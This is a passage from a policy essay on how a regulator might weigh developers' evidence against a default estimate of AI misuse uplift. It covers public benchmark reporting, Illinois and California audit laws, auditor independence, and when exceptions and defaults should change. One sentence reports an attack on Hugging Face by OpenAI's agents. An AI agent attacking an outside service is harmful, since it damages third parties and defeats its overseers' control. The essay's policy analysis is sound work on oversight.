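Public reports are currently a poor substitute for this. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiles about 100,000 benchmark results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Different test settings can explain such gaps without dishonesty, but readers often can't check, because 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic detail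 needed to repeat the test. Developers' own reports were the least complete. An eight-week laboratory trial will be even harder to verify from public documents than a benchmark score.

### Who could check the evidence

Illinois has the most developed American law on outside audits of AI developers. From 2028, SB 315 requires companies that develop the most advanced models and have yearly revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and the auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. Auditors must have access to all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes.

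These auditors will check whether the developer has complied with the act, which includes following the developer's own safety framework. They won't measure uplift. If the developer committed in its framework to register every uplift trial and report the results, an auditor would have to check whether it had done so. The audits could then help uncover hidden trials, although the act doesn't require developers to make this commitment.

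A regulator might not see everything the auditor finds. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the act gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted report. Officials get a redacted copy, and the developer keeps the full one for as long as it deploys the model plus five years. A regulator deciding whether to accept a rebuttal would need an explicit right to see at least the full, unredacted list of trials and their results.

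The Illinois act's definition of "catastrophic risk" is also useful for designing a trial. It excludes risk from information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. Active Site's internet-only comparison group fits that definition well.

A regulator could give an audited trial more weight than an unaudited one without automatically accepting its conclusion. California takes a similar approach to AI audits in two laws signed in September 2026, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Audits are voluntary, but if someone sues a developer over harm from its model, the fact that the developer had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The laws also require AI auditors to register with the state, let them apply for official status as "independent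 verification organizations", and bar them from reviewing their own earlier work.

Even an auditor with no shares in a developer may want to be hired again. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that a METR staff member told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. An expert group advising the state therefore recommended in November 2026 that the state consider assigning auditors to developers itself. That would suit rebuttals, where the developer has an obvious interest in a friendly reviewer. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says the group also wants mandatory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The legislature would still have to turn these recommendations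 into law.

Evaluators can also come to depend on a company for money. METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR did the work with a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. A public fund, paid for by fees on every large developer, would let evaluators buy what they need without asking the company they are investigating.

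Developers can also invite outside evaluators. The four organisations OpenAI chose in November 2026 can get access to unfinished versions of models, source code, and training and evaluation data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This access is enough to find problems that no outsider could see. But they assess whether OpenAI's models behave as intended and whether its safeguards work, so their work doesn't replace a trial of what people can achieve with a model.

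The federal government is currently a weak source of independent evidence. The White House accord that six companies signed calls for external audits, but CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* describes it as voluntary and nonbinding. Bipartisan proposals in Congress to require audits haven't become law, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. The government's centre for testing AI has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research, and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

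### When an exception should expire

The evidence behind an exception determines which changes should end it. For example, Active Site's trial estimates what people can achieve with the safety classifiers switched off. That estimate doesn't become outdated if a developer weakens its classifiers, but it may if the developer trains the model further. A test of whether criminals can pass a company's vetting can remain valid for a new version of the model, but not for a new vetting process.

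Illinois already requires a developer to publish a new report on a model's risks when it releases a "substantially modified" version, but the developer's own framework describes how it decides what counts as substantial. A developer with a valuable exception would have a reason to call every change minor, so the regulator should decide which changes end an exception.

Old evidence can keep some value after the exception ends. Suppose a new version's uplift could plausibly be anywhere from half to twice that of the version tested. If the regulator widens the trial's range to match, the trial's weight falls from 75% to 58%. The combined estimate rises from 1.7 to 1.9, and the chance of more than twofold uplift rises from 29% to 47%. Since newer models are usually more capable, the regulator should probably raise the trial's central figure as well. The developer would then need a smaller new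 trial than if it had no earlier evidence, but it couldn't rely on the old one indefinitely.

### When to change the default

Many successful rebuttals may mean that a default is wrong, but they don't prove it. Suppose the threefold default is correct, and its range of 1 to 9 describes real differences between models. About half of all models would have an uplift below threefold, and their developers would be the most likely to submit evidence. The regulator might therefore see even 20 successful rebuttals of a correct default.

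The regulator could learn much more by testing randomly chosen models. If the default were correct, there would be only about a 1% chance that nine or more of ten such models had results below threefold. Such a result would be a good reason to lower the default for all developers, including those that had never objected. Random tests could also show that the default was too low, which developers' rebuttals would be unlikely to reveal.

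Sometimes a single rebuttal should be enough to change the figure for other models too. The range of 1 to 9 might describe experts' uncertainty about a figure that is much the same for every model, as when the two groups in SaferAI's pilot disagreed about how much hacking exercises resemble real crime. A good trial of one model would then be evidence about all of them. The regulator should ask why a rebuttal succeeded, and change only one company's figure if the reason was that company's unusual training method, but every similar model's figure if the reason was that beginners can't turn a model's advice into laboratory work.

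Once the regulator has used a trial to revise the default, it can't also count that trial in a developer's favour. If it lowers the default to the combined estimate of 1.7 and a developer then submits the same trial, the formula would reduce the estimated chance of more than twofold uplift from 29% to 13% without any new evidence.
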